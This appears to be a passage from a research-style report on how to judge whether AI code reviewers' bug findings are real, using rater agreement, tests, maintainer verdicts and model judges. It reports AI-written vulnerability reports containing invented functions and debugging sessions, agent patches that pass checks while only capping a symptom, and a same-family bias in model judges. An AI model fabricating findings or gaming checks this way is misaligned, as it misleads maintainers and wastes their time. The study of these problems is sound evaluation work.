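The short list had no better category for many of the reports. For example, the model labeled a report about the misspelling "Trasaction" in some code as a bug, whereas the correction counts as refactoring under Herzig's labels.

People can agree closely on whether an issue report describes a bug. In *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021), two raters practised with Herzig's guidelines and then reached an alpha of 0.974 on 470 reports. In *An Exploratory Characterization of Bugs in COVID-19 Software Projects* (2020), two authors reached a kappa of 0.9. An additional rater had a kappa of 0.80 with the first author, so some of the two authors' agreement may have come from working together.

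These numbers are far above the 0.13 for the CardDemo findings, but issue reports can be much easier to judge. Herzig's rules let a judge read the developers' discussion and, if necessary, the code that resolved the report. By then the developers have decided how the software should behave. A new finding from a language model comes with no such discussion or resolution, so judges will probably agree about it less often.

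Agreement also tends to drop when the question leaves more room for interpretation. In the COVID-19 study, the additional rater's kappa with the two authors fell to 0.65 and 0.68 when the raters had to categorize the bug described in a report. In *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023), alpha for the type of bug was below 0.667, the paper's threshold for poor agreement. In the paper's example, raters could reasonably label a review comment about how to implement a feature so that it fits its intended use as either a comment on the design of the solution or a comment on the intended use.

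### What to do about disputed findings

A written definition of a bug is most useful when it covers borderline cases. Herzig's rules count any report of a null-pointer exception, a common kind of crash in Java, as a bug. They exclude a class that breaks a Java convention by defining `equals()` without `hashCode()`, as long as nothing fails. Readers who would classify these cases differently can see how they were classified and recalculate the results.

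A definition takes time to get right. Herzig and colleagues refined theirs as conflicts came up, and Menzner and Leidner say that labeling guidelines typically need several rounds of revision. Each change may require judges to recheck earlier verdicts. Rules can also produce agreement without making the verdicts sensible. If the rules call every missing null check a bug, judges will agree on them, and a model that flags them all will appear precise, even where the value can never be null.

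Judges can discuss bugs until they agree, which clears up misreadings and lets them share what they know about a project. In *Not All Bugs Are the Same* (2019), agreement on the root causes of bugs rose from an alpha of 0.65 to 0.76 and then 0.96 over three rounds with discussion in between. Some of the rise may be due to memory, because the inspectors also re-sorted reports they had already discussed.

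Discussing a disputed finding takes the time of at least two people, and the verdicts they agree on are no longer independent, so agreement should be measured before the discussion. The two raters for *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* saved time by splitting the remaining 1,410 reports between them once their agreement was high. This was reasonable after an alpha of 0.974, but any later disagreements would have gone unnoticed. Splitting the reports would be a poor choice for findings like the ones about CardDemo's screens.

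When two judges disagree, a senior tie-breaker guarantees an answer and can bring knowledge they lack. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, the tie-breaker was an author who hadn't taken part in the initial labeling. This author reviewed both sets of labels and, when necessary, discussed the reasons with the original judges.

A tie-breaker is much less suitable when the judges differ about severity or scope, because one person's preference then decides every close case. In the mostly real set of 100 findings, the share of false findings would be 2% if a lenient tie-breaker accepted all eight disputed findings and 10% if a strict one rejected them all. In the Apache study, a committee of three settled conflicts instead, which reduces the influence of any one person's preference but takes more time.

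A study can also publish how many judges chose each verdict. Under majority rule, a finding that wins five votes to none counts the same as one that wins three to two, but publishing the votes preserves the difference. Menzner and Leidner recommend this for tasks with more than one defensible answer. Readers of the CardDemo results can trust the findings about data while deciding for themselves whether the old screens matter.

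Voting is useful only with several judges. Five people judging 24 findings give 120 verdicts, which would take about 19 hours at the pace of Kim and colleagues' experts. A three-to-two split also doesn't show whether the two were mistaken or had a stricter standard, unless they gave reasons. Someone still has to decide whether to change the code, and anyone calculating an error rate needs a rule for undecided findings.

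The votes matter when researchers use experts to test another judge, such as a language model. If experts split three to two, marking the model wrong for siding with the two would penalise a defensible answer. One solution is to let each expert tick every verdict they would accept. Menzner and Leidner's method can then measure agreement box by box. Suppose one expert ticks only "violation" for the warning about symbolic links, while the other ticks both "violation" and "not a violation". They agree on one of the two boxes, or 50%. If the second expert had to pick one verdict, the study would record either full agreement or none.

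This approach has weaknesses too. Adding eight irrelevant boxes that both experts leave empty would raise their agreement from 50% to 90%, and Menzner and Leidner warn about this kind of inflation. If experts ticked every box, a model could never be marked wrong. A study could limit this by asking experts to justify each extra verdict with a specific reading of the requirement or an assumption about the input.

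## Confirming a finding by running the code

When experts disagree about what a piece of code does, running it is usually quicker than more discussion, and anyone can repeat the test. But a bad test can wrongly confirm or reject a finding.

### From a finding to a test

To test a finding, an adjudicator restates it as an input, the behaviour the requirements call for, and the behaviour the reviewer predicts instead. For the finding about similar directory names in the file-opening function, the input is `/safedir_old/keys.txt`. The function should refuse this path with a `PermissionError`, and the reviewer says it won't. For the false finding about `..`, the input is `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, and the required and predicted behaviours are the same as for the first finding.

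Both findings then become short tests, written here for the Python testing tool pytest. Each passes only if the function refuses the path.

```python
import pytest

def test_similar_directory_name():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        get_file("/safedir_old/keys.txt")

def test_parent_directory():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        get_file("/safedir/../etc/passwd")
```

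The test for similar names fails on the original function. The function either opens the file or reports that it is missing, and both results show that the path got past the check. The adjudicator then substitutes the repaired check, which compares whole directory names, and the test passes. This confirms the finding, because the task rules out the behaviour and correcting the claimed fault removes it.

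The test for `..` passes because the original function refuses the path. This refutes the finding, since the reviewer named this exact input. The test would not refute a vaguer claim that callers can escape `/safedir`, and that claim is true.

Running the test on repaired code guards against tests that fail for the wrong reason. Suppose the reviewer defends the `..` finding with a new path, `/safedir/../safedir_old/keys.txt`. The original function lets this path through, so a test that expects it to be blocked fails. The reviewer blamed the function for not resolving `..`, but the test still fails after someone adds a line that resolves it, because the real cause is the faulty comparison of directory names.

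The two runs can turn out in four ways:

| Original code | Code with the proposed fix | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Test fails | Test passes | The behaviour occurs and the fix removes it |
| Test fails | Test fails | The test is broken, the fix is inadequate or the cause lies elsewhere |
| Test passes | Test passes | The behaviour does not occur on this input |
| Test passes | Test fails | The fix breaks something that worked |

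Jin and Chen used this principle to build an automatic filter for cases where a model rejects a program and proposes a correction. The filter runs the original and corrected programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra generated ones. If both versions pass and behave alike, or if only the corrected version fails, the filter overrules the rejection. If both fail, the extra tests may be checking for something the task doesn't require, so the filter uses only the benchmark's own tests and has the model judge again. The filter can still dismiss a true finding if the reviewer spots a real defect that no test covers but proposes a wrong correction. Bianchi and colleagues assessed corrections to real mistakes and found that about a quarter of the corrections were wrong.

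### A failing test shows only what the code does

A failing test shows that a behaviour occurs, but whoever wrote the test also chose the expected result and may have invented it. Maaz and colleagues told their bug-finding agent to test only properties explicitly claimed for the code. Many of the reports they sampled still did not describe valid bugs, although each included a failing test.

A test can also call code in a way that no user can. Most of the false findings that Liu and Böhme read described problems that the rest of the project prevents, but a test that called the function directly could have "confirmed" them. The agent is therefore instructed to check which inputs a function's callers actually pass.

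*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* ran the same agent with newer models on ten programs, including databases and compilers. Its researchers filed 180 reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected three, and not yet replied to 68, so the final share confirmed could be anywhere from 48% to 98%.

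Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, call a test a "weak catch" if it passes on the existing code and fails on a proposed change. A weak catch is also a "strong catch" if the change introduced a bug. A weak catch doesn't necessarily indicate a bug, because most code changes are supposed to alter behaviour. Of 22,126 generated tests, 231 were weak catches. Meta's staff picked out promising failures and, for 41 of them, asked engineers whether the change in behaviour was intended. The engineers confirmed eight bugs (19.5%), four of which would have caused serious failures.

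False alarms at Meta often came from faulty mocks, which stand in for other parts of a system, and from tests that required particular internal calls. Some tests failed only because a server was down.

A fix that makes a failing test pass doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. They also gave two coding agents the competition's vulnerabilities and inputs that triggered them. Among patches that passed every automatic check, experts found that 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent were wrong. Some patches capped the number of repetitions in an infinite loop, which stops the symptom but leaves the cause in place.

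### A failed reproduction refutes little

*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that two tools had written from reports of real bugs. A test succeeded if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one. Of 994 tests, 435 did not succeed, even though the bugs existed. The most common problem was an environment error, such as a missing module, in 120 tests. Another 101 tests used a library incorrectly, 58 checked for the wrong result and 35 supplied the wrong input.

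The same mistakes can also produce false confirmations. One bug report concerned a Django command that crashed when a database table had a reserved word as its name. The generated test never created the table, so it crashed for that reason instead. Someone who ran it only on the buggy version would have seen the expected crash and might have concluded that the bug was real. When the researchers added a sentence about using Django's database library properly to the bug report, the tool wrote a correct test. Similar hints fixed seven of the 11 failed tests they tried this on.

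A correct demonstration of a bug can fail if the adjudicator runs it only once. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one bug in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each demonstration 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran their own demonstrations once and discarded valid ones.

A failed reproduction counts more against a finding the more often the method succeeds with real bugs. *Echo* (Fei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 66% success rate on SWT-Bench Verified, a benchmark of reports about Python projects. Filippelli and colleagues report 62% for the tool OpenHands and 46% for the tool AssertFlip, both using GPT-5-mini. An older study, *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), found that tests written by program-repair agents triggered the reported bug only about 40% of the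 time.

Reproduction rates can be far lower for other software. According to *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), the best general-purpose tool reproduced under 14% of 225 reported bugs in the code around AI agents. In *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026), a language model had one attempt to turn each bug report about a web interface into a script. These scripts reproduced 1% to 5% of the bugs, depending on the dataset. They often failed because the report left out some of the setup or the page changed while the script was running.

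Suppose that a share $q$ of a reviewer's findings are real, and that a tool reproduces a share $s$ of the real ones and never "reproduces" a false one. After a failed attempt, the probability that the finding is real is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}$$

If half the findings are real and the tool reproduces 66% of real bugs, a finding that it fails to reproduce still has a 25% chance of being real. If the tool reproduces only 5% of real bugs, the chance is 49%, so the adjudicator learns almost nothing from a failed attempt.

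### More than 80 agents and one test

A well-aimed test can nevertheless overturn a finding that every reviewer accepts. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. More than 80 agents took part in the first campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They endorsed a reported flaw in how it handles encrypted messages, and those who agreed included reviewers assigned to attack the claim. Ten agents assigned to this finding, including a senior arbiter, confirmed it unanimously.

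The supposed flaw was that OpenSSL responded differently to two kinds of invalid message, which could help an attacker. An instance of the model that had not seen the earlier discussion compiled the library and tested three cases. Both kinds of invalid message got the same response, so the flaw did not exist. The agents had all assumed that something true of the original message would also be true of altered ones.

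Agarwal then made testing compulsory for security findings. In the final procedure, a candidate finding must survive four stages. The survivor counts below are calculated from Agarwal's reported rejection rates of about 63% at stage A and 42% of the remainder at stage B.

| Stage | What happens | Candidates left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Agents propose possible defects | About 171 | 100% |
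| A | One agent argues for the finding and two try to refute it | About 63 | 37% |
| B | Two agents argue for it and three against | About 37 | 21% |
| C and D | Someone or something runs a test, and a model from a different family reviews the finding | About 36 | 21% |

By these figures, the last two stages together removed about one candidate, but Agarwal says that the different model alone removed about five. The numbers are inconsistent partly because one person assigned rejections to stages afterward and some campaigns added candidates along the way. We can't tell from these numbers how many false findings the tests caught. In two campaigns, the finished procedure rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

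A rejected candidate could still be real. Agents unanimously rejected an overflow in the colour-management library lcms2 because triggering it seemed to require an impractically large file. Agarwal had another agent look for other ways to trigger it, and that agent found a much smaller file that worked. The bug now has an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. Nobody measured how many other real bugs the procedure rejected.

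Tests went wrong in this project too. A demonstration of a supposed leak in wolfSSL, another encryption library, detected its own calculation rather than anything the library did. Agarwal added a rule that demonstrations must measure the target's behaviour.

### Requiring a demonstration

Some organisations now expect people who report vulnerabilities to confirm them first. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, announced in May 2026, requires reports to the company's bug bounty programme to include a working demonstration of the harm. It also requires senders to check the output of any AI tool before submitting it. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes the many unproven reports that led to the change.

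GitHub treats a report that only says what a flaw "could lead to" as incomplete rather than false. If a report falls in a category that GitHub has already excluded, GitHub closes it as "Not Applicable", which may hurt the sender's reputation on HackerOne, the platform that handles submissions. If a report shows no significant security impact but leads to a fix, the sender gets branded merchandise instead of money.

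A working demonstration proves what the code does, but GitHub may still reject the report because its policy doesn't count that behavior as a vulnerability. GitHub says that many reporters describe the behavior accurately but misjudge who is responsible for security. For example, a user who downloads a malicious project may run harmful code, but GitHub considers the user responsible for deciding whether to trust the project. GitHub's announcement gives no figures on how many real vulnerabilities go unreported because the finder can't build a demonstration.

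The AI Cyber Challenge tested the same approach without people. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems received 13 reports like those from static-analysis tools, which look for faults without running the code. Eight of the reports were valid, and each system could submit a verdict on each one.

Three teams relied mainly on inputs that triggered a failure. Their systems called a report valid when it matched such an input, and generally submitted nothing otherwise. Trail of Bits judged one report and Fuzzing Brain seven, all correctly. Team Atlanta, which won the competition overall, judged eight and got two wrong. None of the three could identify an invalid report, because failing to find a triggering input doesn't prove that none exists.

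Two teams that relied on a language model's judgement could call reports invalid as well as valid. One team judged ten of the 13 reports correctly and the other judged nine. Both scores are higher than the eight a system would get by calling every report valid, but with so few reports, they are weak evidence that the models could tell valid reports from invalid ones.

Team Atlanta's mistakes may have come from loose matching. Its paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), says the system accepted a report if a triggering input reached the reported location, or if a patch was consistent with the report. An input can reach that location and cause a failure unrelated to the reported fault, much as Song's program could match a wrong complaint to a planted error on the same line.

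Teams also handled unreproduced reports differently. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits withheld a verdict. Fuzzing Brain's system, described in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), sent undecided reports on for further attempts to trigger the fault. Theori's system marked a report invalid if it matched nothing on the system's list of suspected bugs, but changed the verdict if new evidence turned up. A study of precision would get very different results depending on whether it withheld a verdict on these reports or counted them as false.

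### Findings that are hard to test

Some findings don't predict a failure that a test could detect, or predict one that is hard to produce:

- *Design.* A reviewer may object that a program divides its work badly between two modules, although every output is correct.
- *Maintainability.* Copying the same check into five files makes later changes riskier, but the program may work perfectly today.
- *Missing documentation.* A test can show how the file-opening function treats symbolic links, but not whether its documentation should have warned callers about them.
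- *Hidden behaviour.* A test of cronie, which runs scheduled jobs, had to exceed one of the program's limits before it could reveal how cronie read a line of its configuration.
- *Rare timing faults.* Two operations may conflict only when they happen at almost the same moment.

An adjudicator can test for a rare timing fault by running the code many times. If the fault appears in a fraction $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a fault that appears in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it is 99% with one run and 37% with 100 runs. It takes about 300 runs to bring the chance below 5%. The runs must also happen under conditions where the fault can occur, which a test machine with only one user may never provide.

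## Taking the verdict from developers and maintainers

No test can settle a complaint about a program's design or documentation, but the people who own the code routinely decide about such complaints. A study can use their decisions, counting a finding as real if the author changes the code in response or a maintainer accepts the report. The owners can also settle what an ambiguous requirement means, as with the warning about symbolic links. The weakness is that developers are deciding what to do next rather than labelling data, and they can have many reasons for doing nothing.

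### How CodeReviewBench turns commits into verdicts

The larger part of CodeReviewBench, the benchmark with the list of 136 expert-chosen issues, uses developers' behaviour. Every day, Zhang and colleagues search GitHub's public activity record for pull requests on which any of 25 review bots has commented, and sample up to 500 per bot. They analyse only the ones that developers merged. For each, they arrange the bot's comments and everything that followed in order of time, and GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, then works in three steps:

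1. It lists each suggestion in the bot's comments that a developer could act on.
2. It reads the later commits, comments and review decisions, and lists each problem that someone fixed.
3. It matches the suggestions with the fixes.

A suggestion is a true positive if it raises substantially the same concern that a fix addresses, even if it covers only part of the problem. Unmatched suggestions are false positives, and unmatched fixes indicate defects that the bot missed.

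Suppose a bot comments that the file-opening function lets similar directory names through, that the `"r"` is redundant, and that a path containing `..` escapes. The author fixes the directory comparison, adds a check for empty paths, and merges. Judged by the author's changes, the bot's precision is one in three and its recall is one in two. The true but trivial comment about `"r"` and the false one about `..` get the same label, because the author acted on neither.

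A match also doesn't prove that the bot persuaded anyone. The author may have fixed the directory comparison because a colleague asked for it or a test failed.

### What silence means

More than half of about 518,000 merged pull requests that bots had reviewed showed no human activity after the review. About 61% had no later commit and 75% had no later human comment. The bot's comments may have been useless, or nobody may have read them. The share of requests with a human response ranged from about 32% to 61% across tools. Zhang and colleagues attribute this variation to where teams use each tool rather than to its quality. Some tools run mainly inside automated pipelines, where few people reply.

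They therefore score a tool only on requests with at least one human comment or commit after the bot's review. They also exclude requests that bots opened and, for each tool, include at most 50 requests per author in each repository. These filters keep 41% of the data.

Removing the requirement for a human response barely changes the reported average precision, which goes from 59.6% to 59.2%. But removing it added only about 10,600 scored requests to the original 88,155, even though the requirement excludes roughly half of all requests. Most of the requests without a response apparently got no score either way, since they contain no later fixes to match. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the comments on them were any good.

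Unanswered comments are also a problem in the pull requests that remain. A developer who fixes one problem and ignores four others has responded, so the four count as false positives. They still count as false positives if the developer fixes them a week later in another pull request, because the matching covers one request at a time.

### Comparing developers' actions with experts' opinions

Zhang and colleagues asked experts to repeat the matching for 125 suggestions without seeing the model's decisions. The experts gave a definite answer for 111 and agreed with GPT-5 Nano on 95 of those (85.6%, kappa 0.71). The model missed nine matches that the experts found, and it accepted seven that they rejected. These errors nearly cancel out in the precision figure, since the model accepted 53 of the 111 suggestions and the experts accepted 55. However, the experts worked from the model's own list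 of fixes, so this check can't detect fixes the model overlooked.

In a second check, experts judged whether 150 bot comments were themselves right. They compared the comments with the full set of code changes, without seeing the model's verdict or its summary of the developer's response. Zhang and colleagues counted 60.7% of the comments as identifying real issues.

That figure depends heavily on how they treated partial answers. The experts called only 36 comments accurate without qualification, 80 partially accurate and 34 inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues counted 55 of the 80 partially accurate comments as real because the expert's explanation said that a later change had fixed the problem. This is sensible, because the problem did exist when the bot commented. But the explanations show that the experts could see the developers' fixes in the code. For 55 of the 91 comments counted as real,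 the expert's verdict therefore rests partly on the developer's action, which the experts were supposed to check independently.

In the same data, the experts' assessment of 11 tools had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the tools' precision according to developers' actions. Some of that agreement probably comes from the shared evidence, and four of the tools had eight or fewer comments in the sample. A separate comparison with the expert list avoids the shared evidence and also gave a correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools, though with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.94. Developer action therefore seems a fair guide to which tools are broadly more precise, but not to small differences between them.

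Developers' verdicts are better for ranking tools than for measuring how precise any one tool is. If developers ignored half of every tool's real findings, the ranking wouldn't change, but every tool's precision would look far too low.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model to write review comments, using developers' responses to sort example comments into good and bad. It scored six to nine points higher, on a measure that combines precision and recall, than a model trained with the good and bad examples swapped. This suggests the responses aren't just noise, but the model may have learned which comments developers like to act on, whether or not the comments are true.

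### Real problems ignored, false ones obeyed

Maintainers often ignore real problems because they have no time. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and many senders can't answer questions about their reports.

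Counting only merged fixes can leave out many real bugs. *Issues found*, a tally by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 2,036 potential bugs reported by the firm's open-source initiative. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them, which gives a precision of 23%, and another 213 fixes were still waiting. Trail of Bits lists the other 1,357 as "reported + confirmed", which would make nearly all of the bugs real, but the total also includes reports that were closed during triage, so the true share is probably somewhere in between.

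Developers can also act on a false finding. In *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026), a reader of the news site LWN, raised this worry about Sashiko, which uses language models to review Linux kernel patches. The reader argued that a tool could catch half of the bugs and still make the code worse, if developers introduced twice as many in response to its other comments. A convincing false finding might do damage, though people usually assume that false findings only waste time because developers will see that they are wrong. Another reader replied that they had yet to see Sashiko be wrong when it firmly called something a bug, and that its tentative comments were less reliable. Neither reader had measured how often developers act on false comments.

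If developers act on a false finding, CodeReviewBench counts it as a true positive. Suppose that 60 of 100 findings are real, and that developers fix 40 of the real ones and act on five of the false ones. The measured precision is then 45% instead of the true 60%, and one in nine of the counted true positives is false.

An explicit verdict from a maintainer is more informative than silence, but maintainers make mistakes too. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) describes a Firefox bug report about a crash when uploading files with special characters in their names. A reviewer tried `photo.jpg`, saw no crash and closed the report as invalid. A developer pointed out that the test needed a character such as an ampersand, and the project eventually reopened the report and fixed the bug. A study that collected verdicts on the day the report was closed would have recorded a false positive, so it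 helps to record the date of each verdict and check again later. The paper's appendix labels the case as simulated, so it illustrates how a verdict can go wrong but isn't evidence of how often that happens.

### How curl's verdicts changed

The maintainers of curl sort security reports into vulnerabilities, bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, and reports that are neither. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, publishes the totals on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. An early count, *curl bug-bounty stats*, lists 477 reports. The maintainers had confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs, and dismissed 311.

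Then curl received a flood of reports generated with language models. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October 2026, Stenberg (2026) went through one that described a crash in a function that didn't exist and included an invented debugging session. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports and left HackerOne.

The project returned to HackerOne in March. By then, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the maintainers were confirming 15–16% as vulnerabilities, at least as many as in 2024. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reported that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js had seen a similar improvement. Stenberg attributed the improvement mainly to better tools, since HackerOne had done nothing new that would explain it.

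In November 2026, curl received a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic uses to search open-source projects for security problems. daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives* gives the maintainers' first verdicts, which the last column below shows as percentages.

| Verdict | Early count (477 reports) | 2026, before the batch | OSS Scanner batch (45 findings) |
|---|---|---|---|
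| Vulnerability | 15% | 15–16% in spring | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 19% | About 43% | 80% |
| Neither | 65% | About 40%, by subtraction | 9% |

The share of reports that described an ordinary bug more than doubled between the early count and spring 2026. A researcher who counted only confirmed vulnerabilities would miss this and conclude that the reports were no better. The 40% is rough, because the two shares it comes from may cover different months. It also isn't the share of reports that were invented. Made-up reports had almost disappeared by spring, according to Stenberg, but people still report behaviour that the documentation describes, and several people may report the same flaw.

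The batch of 45 findings can produce three very different precision figures. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about them.

| What counts as real | Findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainers call it a vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
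| The maintainers have dealt with the problem | 30 | 67% |
| The maintainers agree that there is a problem | 41 | 91% |

The scanner labeled all 45 findings as vulnerabilities, and 11% is the fair measure of that claim. The better figure for whether the model described real faults in the code is 91%. daniel.haxx.se makes much the same distinction, saying that the reports are high in quality but claim vulnerabilities far too readily. The finding that was completely wrong shows why iabervon's worry is reasonable, since it recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

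Curl had also begun to raise its requirements for the lowest severity level of vulnerability, so it more often classed problems that were very unlikely to occur in practice as ordinary bugs. Many new reports relied on combinations of options that no real application was likely to use, and the maintainers were already struggling with the workload. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities under the old standard, so part of the drop to 11% may come from the stricter standard rather than the scanner. Comparing a reviewer's precision over time requires judging the old and new findings by the same standard.

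Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked for low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can object to a verdict. The maintainers reassess if the argument is convincing. Even if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in the CVE catalogue, someone else can have it listed through the catalogue's appeals process.

None of these percentages reflects how much a single finding can matter. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, which under rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A precision figure gives this vulnerability the same weight as each of the five low-severity ones in the November batch.

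### Checking reports before maintainers see them

Stenberg says that curl's maintainers need hours or days to assess each report, and that better reports take longer. He also quotes an estimate by Contrast Security, which sells security software, that reviewing the 3,560 findings from a $315 scan would cost $128,000 at half an hour per finding.

GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried having their own staff do most of this work in a pilot called Codename MDASH. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each problem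 was real and worked out a fix. The manual checks took about two days per project. The maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the projects, said that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could begin.

The drop from thousands of findings to 99 doesn't give the model's precision. Some of the discarded findings were duplicates, and others may have been true but too minor to send. Readers could calculate precision only if the companies published how many findings the researchers checked and why they rejected each one.

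The maintainers' response doesn't establish the precision of the 99 reports either. By 15 November, they had fixed 55 of the problems, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. Counting only fixed problems as real would put precision at 56%, and counting only those with released fixes would put it at 14%. Both figures will rise as the maintainers work through the remaining reports, even though the reports stay the same.

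## Using language models to judge findings

Reading findings, running tests and waiting for maintainers all take time, so many studies use another language model to judge the findings. This *model judge* can do two quite different jobs: matching findings to a list of known defects, and deciding whether findings that aren't on any list are real.

Suppose the reference list for the file-opening function has one entry, that similar directory names get through. A reviewer also falsely reports that `/safedir/../etc/passwd` escapes. A judge matching findings to the list only has to notice that this isn't the listed problem, while a judge adjudicating the finding has to work out why the function refuses the path, which the reviewer failed to do.

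Judging findings is harder than a judge's general skill would suggest, because a reviewer's false findings are statements that one language model has already got wrong, not a random sample of statements about code. A judge with similar training may make the same mistakes. A model that correctly judges 95% of statements about Python could still accept most of a similar model's errors. The judge may also lack the same information as the reviewer, such as how the rest of a program calls a function. More than 80 agents endorsed the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw before one of them ran a test.

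Some studies combine matching and adjudication. In Kumar's benchmark, GPT-5.2 labels findings "confirmed" by matching, but chooses between "plausible" and "fabricated" by adjudication. A single agreement figure for all three labels doesn't show which task the judge does badly.

### An audit of 1,309 explanations

To find out how often the reviewers in the hardware benchmark were right for the wrong reason, Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the explanations for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts. The judges saw the specification, the buggy module, the correct module and the output of the failed simulation, but not the name of the reviewer. They chose one of three labels:

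- *Grounded*: the explanation identifies the real defect, at least in part.
- *Spurious*: it makes a false technical claim and misses the real defect.
- *Vague*: it offers only a general complaint, such as "incorrect logic".

Gemini 3.1 Pro settled the disagreements, and a person checked every spurious label. The judges' final labels were 1,234 grounded (94%), 50 spurious and 23 vague, with two still in dispute. The table shows five of the 12 reviewers, each of which saw 114 correct and 114 buggy modules.

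| Reviewer | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules flagged | Grounded explanations | Spurious explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 112 | 103 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 84 | 47 | 12 |

GPT-4.1 flagged two more buggy modules than Claude Haiku 5.5 but explained the bugs in seven fewer. A reviewer that rejects most modules will flag most of the buggy ones, even if it hasn't found the bugs.

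When a model rejects faulty code for the wrong reason, its explanation can mislead whoever has to fix the code. One module was supposed to look for a pattern in the last nine bits it had received, but eight of the nine bits never moved. Gemma 4 31B rejected the module because it claimed that the line that reports a match lacked a delay. The correct module had the same line, so a developer who trusted the explanation would have changed a good line and left the bug in place.

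Counting verdicts can even penalise the most accurate reviewer. On the module with the faulty reset, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all failed to find the defect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 got credit anyway for blaming a legal construct, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rightly accepted the construct and got its only miss in the benchmark.

An explanation that names the real defect and adds a false complaint still counts as grounded, so the 94% does not measure precision. The judges also knew that every module was buggy and could compare it with a correct one, which made their job closer to matching than to adjudication. The result is weak evidence of how well they would judge a finding about ordinary code, where they would have no correct version to compare.

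The judges agreed on 93% of the explanations, but kappa was only 0.54 because both called most explanations grounded and would have agreed on about 84% by chance. They disagreed about 97 explanations, more than the 75 that ended up with any label other than grounded. So the overall rate of grounded explanations is more trustworthy than the label on any one doubtful explanation. Even if none of the disputed explanations were grounded, at least 1,137 of the 1,309 (87%) would be.

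The human check confirmed 48 of the 50 spurious labels. In the other two cases the reviewer had been right, including one where Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended thinking, had pointed out bits that never changed. Checking only spurious labels can never lower a reviewer's score, because it misses false explanations that the judges called grounded. A separate audit of 96 grounded explanations, eight per reviewer, found none that described an invented fault. The 95% confidence interval still allows an error rate of up to 3.8%, which would mean about 47 more false explanations among all 1,234 grounded ones, nearly as many as the judges caught.

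### Judges that favour their own family

Both of Mahmud's judges rated explanations by models from their own company more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of this preference may be deserved, since the final labels counted 99% of the explanations by Claude models as grounded, compared with 93% of the rest. If the 9 points compare Claude models with all the others, a fair judge would have shown a gap of about 7.

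A better test of bias is to compare two judges on the same explanations. Here are some made-up acceptance rates:

| | Explanations by Claude models | Explanations by GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 98% | 88% |
| GPT judge | 94% | 92% |

The Claude judge accepts 4 percentage points more of the Claude explanations than the GPT judge does, and 4 points fewer of the GPT explanations. If the judges differed only in leniency, one would accept more of both sets of explanations, and if the explanations differed only in quality, both judges would favour the same family equally. The 8-point gap between the two differences suggests that model family affects the judgments, though it doesn't show which judge is biased.

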